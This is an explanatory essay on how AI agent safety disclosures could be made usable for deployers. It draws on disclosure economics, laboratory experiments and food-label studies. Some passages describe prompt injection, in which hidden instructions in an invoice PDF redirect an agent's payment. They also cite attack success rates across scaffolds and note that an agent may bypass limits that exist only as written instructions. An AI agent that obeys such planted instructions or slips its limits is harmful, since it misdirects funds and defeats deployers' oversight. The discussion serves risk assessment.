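# Designing AI Agent Disclosure Requirements That Deployers Can Use

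## What agent safety documentation is and who has to use it

Agent safety documentation is the information that developers of AI agents publish or give to customers about what their systems can do, how they fail and what keeps them within limits. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world, such as email, a browser or a payment system. Deployers, the organizations that use an agent in their own operations and are responsible for the results, need this information most. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, cites a McKinsey survey from summer 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. Few deployers can inspect how an agent works internally, so they depend heavily on what its developer tells them.

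### Why the model is only part of the agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense. Many engineers say "harness" instead, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as two separate layers, but for a buyer both are part of the software around the model. This software lets the system plan a step, carry it out, look at the result and try something else.

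How much harm an agent's mistake can do depends largely on settings outside the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far it can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human has to approve a step. For example, if a model working in an accounting system misreads a bank account number, the result is a faulty draft when the model may only draft entries, but a missing payment when the same model may also send money.

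Experiments also suggest that an agent's safety depends on its scaffold, though the size of the effect varies. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in the files, messages and settings that agents handle during ordinary work. With GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in one scaffold, 23.8% in another and 12.6% in a third. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. Across 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, two of the three scaffolds moved safety scores by less than one percentage point, and the third lowered them by 7.3 points. But the third scaffold's effect differed sharply between models on the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

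Gringras tested how models answer questions, while Bai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could hijack a working agent, where permissions and approval steps matter most. The second kind of test is more relevant to an agent that handles money. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones, which is some evidence that the issue grows as models improve. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to expect a gap between a bare model's answers and an agent's conduct, since the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, but it leaves the size of that gap an open question.

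### Who builds it, who runs it, who uses it

Agent safety documentation involves four parties. The model developer trains the language model. The agent developer, which may be the same company, builds and supplies the agent. The deployer puts the agent into use, and the end user interacts with it day to day. IMDA's map of the supply chain also lists platform and tool providers separately. One organization can hold several roles.

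OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent. Business buyers often face a more complicated arrangement, as with HubSpot's Breeze agents. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer fills in templates and chooses which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call this a "joint product" of platform and business user, and point out that neither side can fully see what the other contributes. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model.

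IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, whoever made the parts. The accountable party is therefore usually the one with the least direct knowledge of the system, and a report on the model alone will not give it the knowledge it lacks. Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

### A company chooses an invoice agent

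Suppose a 300-person company is choosing among three agents to process supplier invoices. Each agent would have access to the company's email and payment system. The company has people who know its accounts well, but nobody whose job is to test AI. Before it signs a contract, it needs answers to six questions.

- What can the agent do without approval? The company needs to know the largest payment the agent can make alone, and whether it can add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. It also matters how the limit works. IMDA advises enforcing approvals through the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only as a written instruction to the model.
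- How often does it err? An overall accuracy rate is of limited help, since a wrong expense code costs a few minutes and a wrong payee may cost the whole invoice.
- How does it respond to hostile instructions in a document? A fraudster can put text in a PDF that directs the agent to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- How do staff stop it? Halting one task and shutting down the whole agent are different controls, and a payment may already be on its way.
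- What does the system log? After a bad payment, someone will have to reconstruct what the agent read and did.
- Who is responsible for what? The three contracts may divide the checking, and the losses, quite differently.

Microsoft sells an agent of roughly this kind, although it prepares invoices and does not pay them. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* clearly covers several of these points. The agent only creates drafts, and a person must approve any new supplier record and must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. Users can stop a task at any point, and administrators can disable the agent for a whole company. The agent works under its own user identity, and a timeline shows each step it took.

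The FAQ gives much less detail on performance. Microsoft reports that it tested the agent on "hundreds of invoice scenarios", compared the results with human reviewers, and also tried malicious invoice content. It gives no figures for either test, so a buyer can't tell how well the agent did. Microsoft instructs customers to review every draft, but the FAQ does not address who bears the loss when a reviewer misses something.

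### The documents a deployer meets

No single document covers all six questions, and most of the documents in circulation had some other purpose to begin with.

A model card briefly describes a trained model's purpose, training and test results. According to Gringras, the safety benchmarks in model cards come from calling the model directly, with no scaffold around it. A system card is a developer's longer report on a released AI system's safety tests and safeguards, and an agent-specific system card covers the agent as well as its underlying model. Results on hostile instructions would most naturally appear in an agent-specific card, but Staufer and colleagues found such cards for only four of the 30 agents they studied.

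Security certificates are more common among business products. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. All three have an advantage over most cards because someone other than the seller has looked at the evidence. But the auditor looks at how the company runs itself, so a developer could hold all three and still sell an agent that pays forged invoices.

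Vendors usually gather their certificates on a trust-centre page, along with privacy statements and summaries of security tests. The amount of detail varies. HubSpot discloses that outside testers tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or the results. Terms of use probably matter more for the sixth question, since they set out in binding form what the vendor does and does not promise. IMDA advises deployers to check them for security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if they find gaps.

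Ordinary product documentation is another source, often the best one on approvals, stopping the agent, and logs, but it is often scattered. For the Payables Agent, Microsoft puts its advice on mailboxes and invoice fraud on an overview page and lists who may configure the agent on a set-up page, so a buyer who reads only the FAQ misses both.

An Agent2Agent (A2A) agent card is a machine-readable file that describes what an AI agent can do and how other software can reach it, but it is not safety documentation. Google published the A2A protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different suppliers could work together. Each card sits at a fixed web address, and the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* compares it to a business card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0, eight of them compulsory, including the agent's name,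 description, version and skills. None of the fields is for safety test results. A developer can sign the card cryptographically, which helps show where the file came from and that nobody has altered it, but a signed card can still contain false claims. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, points out that it also doesn't describe which tools an agent calls inside its own process. Public cards are still rare, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected only 310 after probing 36.1 million internet domains.

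Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for "agent cards" too, but they meant a nutrition label for people to read. It would include the agent's tools, its level of autonomy, a risk assessment and evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has no more access than its job requires. Such a label would help the invoice company a good deal, while an A2A card mainly helps the company's software.

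### Two neighbouring duties

People also use "AI transparency" for two duties that do little to help a buyer. One is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. If the invoice agent emails a supplier to query an amount, the supplier may need to know that no person wrote the message. This disclosure is a single fact, due at the moment of contact, and the deployer often has to supply it. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally pass this duty to their customers.

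The other duty is to report to a regulator. A regulator may have specialist staff and legal powers to demand more information, and it can often receive material in confidence. It may also read that material months after the purchase, perhaps because something went wrong. A developer could fully meet both duties without answering any of the company's six questions.

### Public is not the same as usable

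Targeted transparency rules compel organizations to publish specified facts in a standard format so that others will use them to make choices that reduce a specific risk. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) give the example of the 2010 US health law, which required calorie counts on menus in the hope that both diners and restaurants would change their behavior. Kwoka and Dupey, in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, contrast such rules with freedom-of-information laws, which open government records in general without regard to who needs which facts or in what form.

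Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" that every successful disclosure policy depends on. People have to see the information, understand it and use it in their choices. Companies then have to notice those choices and respond by reducing the risk. Many policies fail at one of these steps. They also name conditions under which governments should look for another tool. One is a lack of agreed measures, which may well be the case for agent safety today.

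A disclosure is usable for a buyer if its intended reader can find it, understand it, compare it with others, trust it and act on it before making the decision it bears on. Each step takes time and skill, and a company of 300 people has little of either to spare. It may do better with an intermediary, such as an auditor, an insurer or a ranking body, that reads the disclosures and passes on a simpler judgement.

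A document can be on the open web and still fail all five. Suppose one of the three invoice agents runs on a model with a long public system card. If the agent's seller never names the model, or the platform selects it automatically, as HubSpot's does, the finance manager has no reason to look for that card.

Even if a deployer finds the safety information, she may misread it. Bai and colleagues recorded one configuration in which the agent identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 54.7%. A developer could truthfully publish only the 92.2% figure, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of attacks the agent stopped.

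She also can't compare the card with those from the other two developers, because they ran different tests. Gringras found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, even though the questions were otherwise identical and the scoring was adapted to match. A ten-point gap between two cards might therefore reflect the tests more than the products. It is also hard for her to trust the card, because it is a self-report, written by the developer whose product it describes, and she has no verification of it, meaning a check against evidence the developer doesn't control.

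The card may also come too late or go out of date. The developer might publish it a month after the company signs, or the seller might move the agent to a newer model and leave the old results online. The developer could guard against the second problem by naming an invalidation trigger, which is a change, such as a new model version or a new tool, after which the disclosure no longer counts as current. Without one, the finance manager can't tell whether the results still describe the agent reading her invoices.

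## Why disclosure should work in theory, and laboratory tests of where it fails

An economist might doubt that the finance manager needs a disclosure law, despite her difficulties. If buyers will pay more for a safer agent, the developer of a safe agent has good reason to publish proof of its safety, and buyers can infer that agents from developers who publish nothing are less safe. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981. Economists call it unravelling, because sellers disclose one after another, starting with those who have the best products.

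### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers each sell an AI agent that processes invoices. The best agent fails on 1% of invoices, the next on 2%, and so on up to 5%. Buyers know the range but can't tell which agent has which rate. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost.

While all five developers stay silent, a buyer expects each agent to fail on 3% of invoices. The developer whose agent fails on only 1% loses sales as a result, so it publishes its rate. Buyers then know that the other four agents fail on 3.5% of invoices on average. The developer whose agent fails on 2% now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too, and the average for the remaining agents rises again.

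| Failure rates of the silent developers | What a buyer expects from a silent developer | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | 3% | The developer at 1% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5% | 3.5% | The developer at 2% |
| 3, 4, 5% | 4% | The developer at 3% |
| 4, 5% | 4.5% | The developer at 4% |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody |

The developer at 5% gains nothing by publishing its rate, but buyers can work it out because it is the only developer that hasn't published. A law requiring disclosure would therefore give buyers no new information.

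Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no system card of their own. Those agents are unlikely to all be the worst on the market, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must fail in the market for AI agents.

Four assumptions matter most. The first is that the facts are verifiable. If the developer at 5% can publish a figure of 1% and nobody can check it, buyers should ignore every figure, including the true ones. The second is that disclosure is cheap. If testing an agent and publishing the result costs more than a developer would earn by looking one percentage point safer, the developer at 4% will stay silent, because the worst buyers can assume is 5%.

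The developers also need a common scale. Gringras found that safety scores depend partly on the format of the test, so a developer whose agent fails 4% of the time could probably find a test on which it fails 1% of the time. Finally, buyers have to notice when a developer publishes no failure rate and treat that as a bad sign. Suppose more than half of them assume an agent with no published rate fails at the average rate of 3%. Even if all the others assume the worst, the average guess is below 4%, so the developer at 4% does better by not publishing.

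A developer that never ran a test has nothing to publish, and buyers can't easily tell it from one that is hiding a bad result. This gives developers some reason not to test.

### Experiments on silence

A laboratory can test fairly directly whether people notice silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high, much as a seller gains when a buyer overrates the product.

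Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. If unravelling had worked, receivers would have treated a missing number as a very low one, and nearly every sender would have revealed. Senders withheld bad numbers because they expected receivers to be too trusting of silence, and on average receivers were, unless they got repeated feedback on what the hidden numbers had been. With feedback straight after every round, play moved towards full disclosure.

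This is a fairly strong argument for a mandate. When buyers seldom learn what sellers withheld, they have little chance to become suspicious, and sellers with bad news can safely say nothing. Requiring sellers to disclose would seem to fix the problem.

### Experiments on complexity

But a seller who has to publish can still make the facts hard to read. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) changed the game to test whether senders would do this. The secret number was now a whole number from 1 to 10, and the sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how long to make the report. A report of length one showed the number itself, while a report of length 20 showed 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

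The experimenters ran 29 main sessions with 294 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each person played 30 rounds, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver, and after each round both players learned the true number, the report length and the guess. The unravelling argument again implies that a sender with a 10 should report it simply, then so should a sender with a 9, and so on, until receivers take any long report to mean a 1.

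Senders didn't behave that way. The average report contained almost ten numbers. When the secret number was 1 or 2, over 72% of senders put 15 or more numbers in their reports, and when it was 9 or 10, over 72% put in five or fewer. Senders also made their reports fairly complex when the secret number was in the middle of the range, and they kept doing so in the second half of the session.

The tactic worked even though most receivers could do the sums. The median guess was correct for every secret number, but on average receivers overestimated a 1 by about 1.2 and underestimated a 10 by only 0.4. Jin and colleagues calculated that a sender with a 2 could expect a payoff 71% higher than if receivers had seen through the complexity. Receivers did somewhat better with practice, but 30 rounds of immediate feedback didn't produce the full disclosure that theory predicts, even though feedback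 had been enough to undermine silence as a tactic in the earlier game.

Most receivers understood why someone would send a long report. After the last round, the experimenters asked them what the secret number had been, on average, behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, lower than the true figure of 3.6, and only 12.6% of receivers overestimated it. Yet during the game, the same people had guessed 4.2 on average when they saw such reports.

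Overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. In some sessions, people also took a short test in adding up 20 numbers, and about a third overestimated how well they had done. Such a person may know that long reports usually mean bad news but still trust their own total of 7 for this one. Jin and colleagues' model of the guesses couldn't reproduce the overestimates of middling numbers with naivety alone, but it could with naivety and overconfidence together.

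This suggests that if a rule requires disclosure in agent documentation but lets developers choose the format, they may include facts they would otherwise have omitted but make them hard to find. In a related experiment on vague reports, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found that policies requiring precision improved communication and left naive receivers better off. For example, a rule could require a single failure rate on a stated test instead of "appropriate performance information".

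A buyer shouldn't assume that a long document is a bad sign, though. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* reports that companies with very good news also file more complex documents than companies with middling news. Nobody in the laboratory game needed a long report, but a developer with an unusually thorough testing programme may need 200 pages to describe it.

Plain wording is also not a complete remedy. In *Getting Through*, McMahon and Naylor distinguish complex language from complex ideas. In their experiment with central bank communications, complex ideas did more than complex language to stop the message getting through, even for people with technical training. Even if a developer rewrites "indirect prompt injection" as "hostile instructions hidden in a document", the finance manager will still have to work out what a 12% success rate for such attacks means for her payment run.

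### What it costs to read

All of this assumes that buyers open the documents. *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2019) reviews research on how investors use company filings and divides the costs of reading them into three kinds. Awareness costs come from learning that a piece of information exists, acquisition costs from getting the document and extracting the fact, and integration costs from working out what the fact means for the decision. Each takes time that the reader could have spent on something else, so reading is an economic choice.

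In its simplest form, the choice comes down to one inequality. A reader consults a document only if

*p × G > C*

where *p* is the chance that the document changes the decision, *G* is the gain from the better decision, and *C* is the cost of processing the document.

Suppose the invoice company is comparing three agents, and each comes with seven documents, such as a model card, a system card, a security certificate, a trust-centre page, terms of use, a product manual and an FAQ. If each document takes 40 minutes to read, all 21 take 14 hours, which costs $840 if the finance manager's time costs $60 an hour. Suppose also that choosing a better agent would save the company $10,000. Reading everything is worthwhile only if there is more than an 8.4% chance that it will change her choice.

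She might reasonably think the chance is lower. If all three sellers publish reassuring generalities, she could spend two working days reading them and still choose the agent she liked in the demonstration. But she has to estimate *p* before she reads, when she doesn't know which of the 21 documents contains the fact that matters.

After the purchase, each new release of the agent may change all seven documents, and rereading them takes four hours and 40 minutes. With monthly releases, that comes to 56 hours a year for one agent. A list of changes would save most of this time, if she trusts the developer to make it complete.

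Now suppose that each developer also supplied a standard summary that takes ten minutes to read. Comparing the three agents would take half an hour and cost $30, and reading would be worthwhile if it had even a 0.3% chance of changing the deployer's mind. This is the best argument for short, standard documents, but the chance of changing the deployer's mind, *p*, matters as much as the cost of reading, *C*. A summary without the payment limit or the test results is quick to read but very unlikely to change the deployer's mind.

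Most transparency rules address only some of the costs of processing a disclosure. Blankespoor and colleagues point out that making a disclosure easier to get reduces awareness and acquisition costs but does little to reduce integration costs. Putting a system card on the web helps the finance manager find it, but doesn't help her interpret or use it.

Lack of awareness alone can seriously limit the use of a disclosure, even among professionals. Levy (2026), in *Hidden Mandatory Disclosure*, studied Form 144, which certain shareholders must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they sell large amounts of restricted stock. The SEC let some of them file only on paper, in a reading room in Washington. A data service sold digital copies for about $30,000 a year, a trivial sum for an investment fund, but Levy found no market reaction to the paper filings. In April 2020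 the SEC closed the room because of COVID-19 and began posting scans online. Trading volume then rose by roughly 10% on the days after a filing.

Levy concludes that investors hadn't known the filings were worth watching. Some SEC officials told him they hadn't known the paper filings existed. The scans were also free and easier to get, so the episode doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of awareness, but $30,000 is unlikely to have deterred large funds.

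Readers can also lack an incentive to read disclosures. Blankespoor and colleagues draw on a 1980 result by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If share prices immediately reflected everything in a company's disclosures, nobody could profit by reading them, so nobody would make the effort. Something similar may hold for buyers of agents. If other companies' careful reading drove unsafe agents off the market, the finance manager could skip the documents and be just as safe. But if every buyer reasoned this way, nobody would read them.

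### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such problems are so common and so hard to fix that legislators should mostly stop relying on disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they examined several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and surveyed the research on whether disclosures work in lending, medicine, consumer contracts and other fields. They concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method.

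Their main argument is that disclosure works only if many things go right. Legislators must identify a real problem and specify the right facts. Sellers must interpret the rule, collect the data and present it honestly. Buyers must then find the information, understand it and use it well. This process can fail even if each step usually succeeds. For example, if each of the buyer's five steps, from finding a disclosure to acting on it, succeeds four times out of five, independently of the others, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

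Ben-Shahar and Schneider give plenty of evidence that individual steps succeed much less often than that. Fewer than 1% of patients in one survey knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. People who do read disclosures often misunderstand them. In one study, prospective members of health plans took an accurate figure, a high rate of hospital stays for pneumonia, as a sign that a plan was generous with treatment, when it was a sign of a worse plan that had failed to vaccinate people.

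In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors' browsing at online software sellers. They found that almost none opened the licence agreement, and that those who did rarely stayed long enough to read much of it. Careful readers therefore seem far too rare to keep sellers honest on everyone's behalf, although a common defence of fine print relies on them to do so.

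Ben-Shahar and Schneider give two reasons to doubt the usual proposal to simplify disclosures. First, complex facts are hard to explain simply. Replacing technical terms with plain language takes many more words, which makes the document too long to read. Second, they cite several attempts at simplification that had disappointing results, including an experiment on shortened mutual-fund disclosures. In a later study, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people different versions of a privacy notice, including one styled as a warning label, before asking for very personal information. The simpler versions made little or no difference to what people understood or agreed to share.

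Even a good form competes with all the others for the reader's attention. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used experiments to design better mortgage forms, and the new forms scored well in the laboratory. But a borrower signing a real mortgage gets at least 50 forms, and the Bureau's is only one of them. No agency has the authority to reduce the total, and each legislator who adds a form uses up a little more of the reader's attention.

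Disclosure rules can also do harm. Collecting data and drafting documents costs a large company roughly as much as a small one, so the expense burdens small companies more. Disclosure can also weaken other legal protections. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive term because the seller hid it, but a seller who has disclosed the term in the required way can argue that it wasn't hidden. A developer that reports a serious weakness on page 140 of a system card might try the same argument against a deployer. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law may also think it has dealt with the problem and never regulate the conduct itself.

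This case is strongest for consumers who face an unfamiliar choice alone, and most of the evidence comes from them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that very simple disclosures can work. A bank that buys dozens of software systems a year may have that expertise. The 300-person company probably doesn't, since it is buying its first agent and its finance manager has as little relevant experience as someone taking out a first mortgage.

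### Fitting information into decisions

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) answered a good part of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument before the two made it. They compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 American and three international. They write that they began as sceptics and ended as pragmatists, because some policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. If they are right, the useful question is why some policies work and others fail.

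Their earlier paper with Elena Fagotto, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), defines success more exactly. A policy has effects if it changes what people do, and it is effective only if those changes advance its purpose. A nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease has effects if shoppers use it to choose cookies with fewer calories, but it isn't effective if those cookies have more saturated fat.

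The idea of the action cycle, in which a published fact changes users' choices and companies respond to those choices, comes from Fung and colleagues. They agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider that the cycle can break at many points, but unlike them, they think designers can predict where by studying how users already make the decision.

People have little time, so they rely on habits and shortcuts and ignore information that doesn't fit them. Fung and colleagues say that information has to become embedded in users' routines, which requires that users see it as valuable for their own goals, that its format, timing and location suit their routines, and that they can understand it. The same conditions apply to companies, since managers respond only to customer behaviour that they can detect and that affects something they care about.

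The restaurant grades of Los Angeles County meet all these conditions. Since the late 1990s, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Diners see the grade at the door, while they are deciding where to eat, and can easily walk on to another restaurant. Fung and colleagues report that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later found, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), that the result on hospital admissions didn't hold up with better data and methods. The grades are still a good example of information that fits a routine, but a weaker example of a policy that improved health.

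State rules on disclosing medical errors met almost none of the conditions, even though the stakes were much higher. The US Institute of Medicine had estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But it often takes an expert investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Few people witness errors, so enforcement is difficult. And patients usually choose a hospital on the advice of a doctor or relative, if they have a choice.

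For disclosure purposes, agent safety currently resembles medical errors more than restaurant hygiene. There is no agreed measure, outsiders see few failures, and buyers may choose a supplier before reading any safety document, though they have more choice than most patients. Fung and colleagues found that hazard labels on workplace chemicals had little impact, partly because even workers who understood them could seldom change jobs or conditions. A company that already runs its accounts on one vendor's platform may be in a similar position when that vendor adds an agent.

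For their detailed analysis, Fung and colleagues selected eight policies that were relatively mature, had strong public mandates and had attracted a lot of research. Rules that had no noticeable effect are less likely to meet those criteria, so the success rate in the sample is weak evidence of how well a new rule would work. The explanations of why particular policies failed are more useful.

### Disclosure with few readers

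Disclosure might still work even if hardly any deployers read the documents, for example through intermediaries. Environmental groups have turned data on toxic pollution into factory rankings that people can search by postcode, and some large employers analyse hospital safety data for their staff. In the inequality above, an intermediary incurs *C* once and spreads it over thousands of buyers. An analyst who spends 14 hours comparing three invoice agents for 1,000 companies spends less than a minute per company.

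Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and don't need it. Fung and colleagues disagree, because private parties can't compel disclosure and only a government can require every company to use the same measures, format and timing. For agents, each side is partly right. A testing company can buy an invoice agent and send it forged invoices without help from the law, but it can't find out how often the agent has paid the wrong supplier at other companies, or what the developer's tests found before release. A mandate would add most where outsiders can't produce the information themselves.

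Disclosure can also work by leading developers to change their conduct because they know they will have to publish. Fung and colleagues found that companies often act before any user does. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures appeared, and food companies brought out healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. An agent developer that must soon publish its test results on forged invoices might fix the worst failures before publishing, which would benefit every customer, including those who never open the card.

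This idea is attractive, but it depends on developers expecting someone to read what they publish. The shareholders in Levy's study also had to disclose their sales, but disclosure on paper doesn't seem to have restrained them. By selling, they avoided losses of about 12% over the following year, which suggests that they were trading on inside information. That advantage disappeared once the SEC put the forms online. A few readers may be enough to restrain developers, but those readers must be likely to find the document and able to act on it.

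### Students in a laboratory and professional buyers

It is hard to say how far the experiments on silence and complexity apply to companies buying software. The players in the complexity game were 25 or younger and played for small sums. They had a minute to respond, couldn't ask the sender a question and couldn't refuse to deal. The experimenters matched them anonymously, so no sender could earn a reputation for clear reports. A corporate buyer can demand a clear answer, ask a colleague to check the figures, insist on a warranty or buy from someone else. Supermarket trials avoid some of these objections because shoppers spend their own money on real food, but they aren't professional buyers either.

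A buyer judging an agent's safety from several incompatible tests also has a much harder task than adding up 20 small numbers, and psychologists have found that people tend to be more overconfident about their own performance on harder tasks. Professional training doesn't remove the effort of reading either. Blankespoor and colleagues found that even sophisticated investors struggle to keep up on days when many companies report their earnings.

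Feedback may be the most important difference. In the silence game, receivers became suspicious only after repeated, immediate feedback. A deployer might discover a misdirected payment months later, or never, and might not connect it with something the developer left out. It will also buy far fewer than 30 agents, so it will have much less chance to learn than the students did.

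## Food labels: field trials and before-and-after studies

Food labels allow a better test of disclosure than a laboratory game, because supermarkets record every purchase and governments have introduced new labels on known dates. Studies of these labels can show whether published facts change what people buy and what companies sell, although choosing a breakfast cereal is much easier than choosing an invoice agent.

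### What the US nutrition panel standardized

Before 1994, US food companies could mostly decide whether to print nutrition information. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 ended that, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the rules for the Nutrition Facts panel. Manufacturers now list the same nutrients in the same order. They also can't choose a flattering serving size, because the FDA sets a reference amount for each type of food, based on how much people usually eat. Beside most nutrients, they print the amount in one serving as a percentage of the Daily Value, a reference amount for a day's diet. The Daily Value for sodium is 2,300 milligrams, so a soup with 460 milligrams per serving shows 20%.

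Serving size matters most for comparing foods, because all the other amounts on the label depend on it. Morrison Foerster's *Summer So Far* (2026), a law firm's review of food regulation, describes a lawsuit that Danone filed against Chobani, a rival yogurt maker, in June 2026. Danone alleges that Chobani inflated the serving size on its large tubs to advertise 20 grams of protein per serving, when a proper serving has about 18. Danone would have little basis for this claim without a standard serving size.

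In *Food Labeling Front of Package Nutrition Information* (2025), the FDA reports that 87% of US consumers say they have looked at the panel and nearly 80% say they use it sometimes or often. Fewer look at saturated fat, sodium and added sugars, the nutrients they should limit. Regular use is also less common among men and among people with less education or lower incomes. Frequent users have healthier diets, but that may be because people who care about their health are more likely to read labels.

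Readers of the panel have to judge for themselves whether 20% is a lot, whereas an interpretive mark on the front of the pack gives them that judgement. Under the FDA's January 2025 proposal, the front of the soup tin would show "High" next to sodium. France's Nutri-Score grades a whole product from A to E, and Chile requires a warning on products that exceed a set limit.

### Salad dressing before and after the law

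The 1994 change allowed a direct test of the unravelling argument. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), the economist Alan Mathios combined supermarket sales records from before and after the law with data on the fat in salad dressings. If unravelling had worked, only the fattiest dressings would have lacked a label before 1994.

All the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the higher-fat ones didn't. The fat content of those unlabeled dressings varied a good deal, so shoppers couldn't tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Once labels became compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of the market. The law gave shoppers information that competition had not, even though fat is cheap to measure and many shoppers wanted to avoid it.

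This before-and-after study can't easily separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. Low-fat food was fashionable in the early 1990s, and some shoppers might have given up the fattiest dressings anyway. The pattern before the law is stronger evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, because it doesn't depend on comparing the periods before and after.

### Marks that need no calculation

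In 2016 the French health authorities had to choose among four front-of-pack labels and asked researchers to test them in real shops. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Two of the labels, Nutri-Score and SENS, summarized the whole product. SENS did this by sorting foods into four coloured groups. The other two rated nutrients separately, Nutri-Couleurs with traffic-light colours and Nutri-Repère with a blue bar chart of daily requirements.

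The researchers randomly chose 60 supermarkets, ten for each label and 20 with no new label. Over ten weeks they put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products and analysed almost 1.7 million purchases. Because they assigned the labels at random, a food trend or an advertising campaign is very unlikely to explain a difference between the groups of shops.

Nutri-Score did best, but its effect was small. Purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category rose by 14%, while purchases of the other labelled products didn't change. The nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by 2.5%. Nutri-Score worked better in categories where products differed more from each other, as one would expect, since grades are of little use for choosing between products that would all get the same one.

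Across the four labels, the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. In one laboratory study that Dubois and colleagues describe, people shopped from a paper catalogue and then, without warning, shopped again from the same catalogue with labels added. All of the labels improved their choices. But people who have just noticed that only the labels are new are likely to pay them unusual attention, and in a supermarket people hurry and buy what they bought last week.

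This is a warning for anyone who designs a disclosure by testing whether readers understand it, because people can understand a label and still ignore it when they shop. The FDA chose its proposed design partly because a black-and-white box with percentages was best at helping people identify healthier food in an experiment (FDA, 2025).

Calorie labels also have small effects. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 25 studies, more than half of them in restaurants or cafeterias. Pooling 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, the reviewers estimated that labels reduce the calories people select by 1.8%, or 11 calories from a 600-calorie meal. They had high confidence in that estimate but low confidence in a larger one for what people eat, 35 fewer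 calories, because most of the studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories.

Clarke and colleagues argue that even a 1.8% effect could matter for public health across a whole population. That reasoning applies less well to AI agents, since a company buys few of them and one bad choice can be expensive. The review didn't measure whether restaurants changed their recipes.

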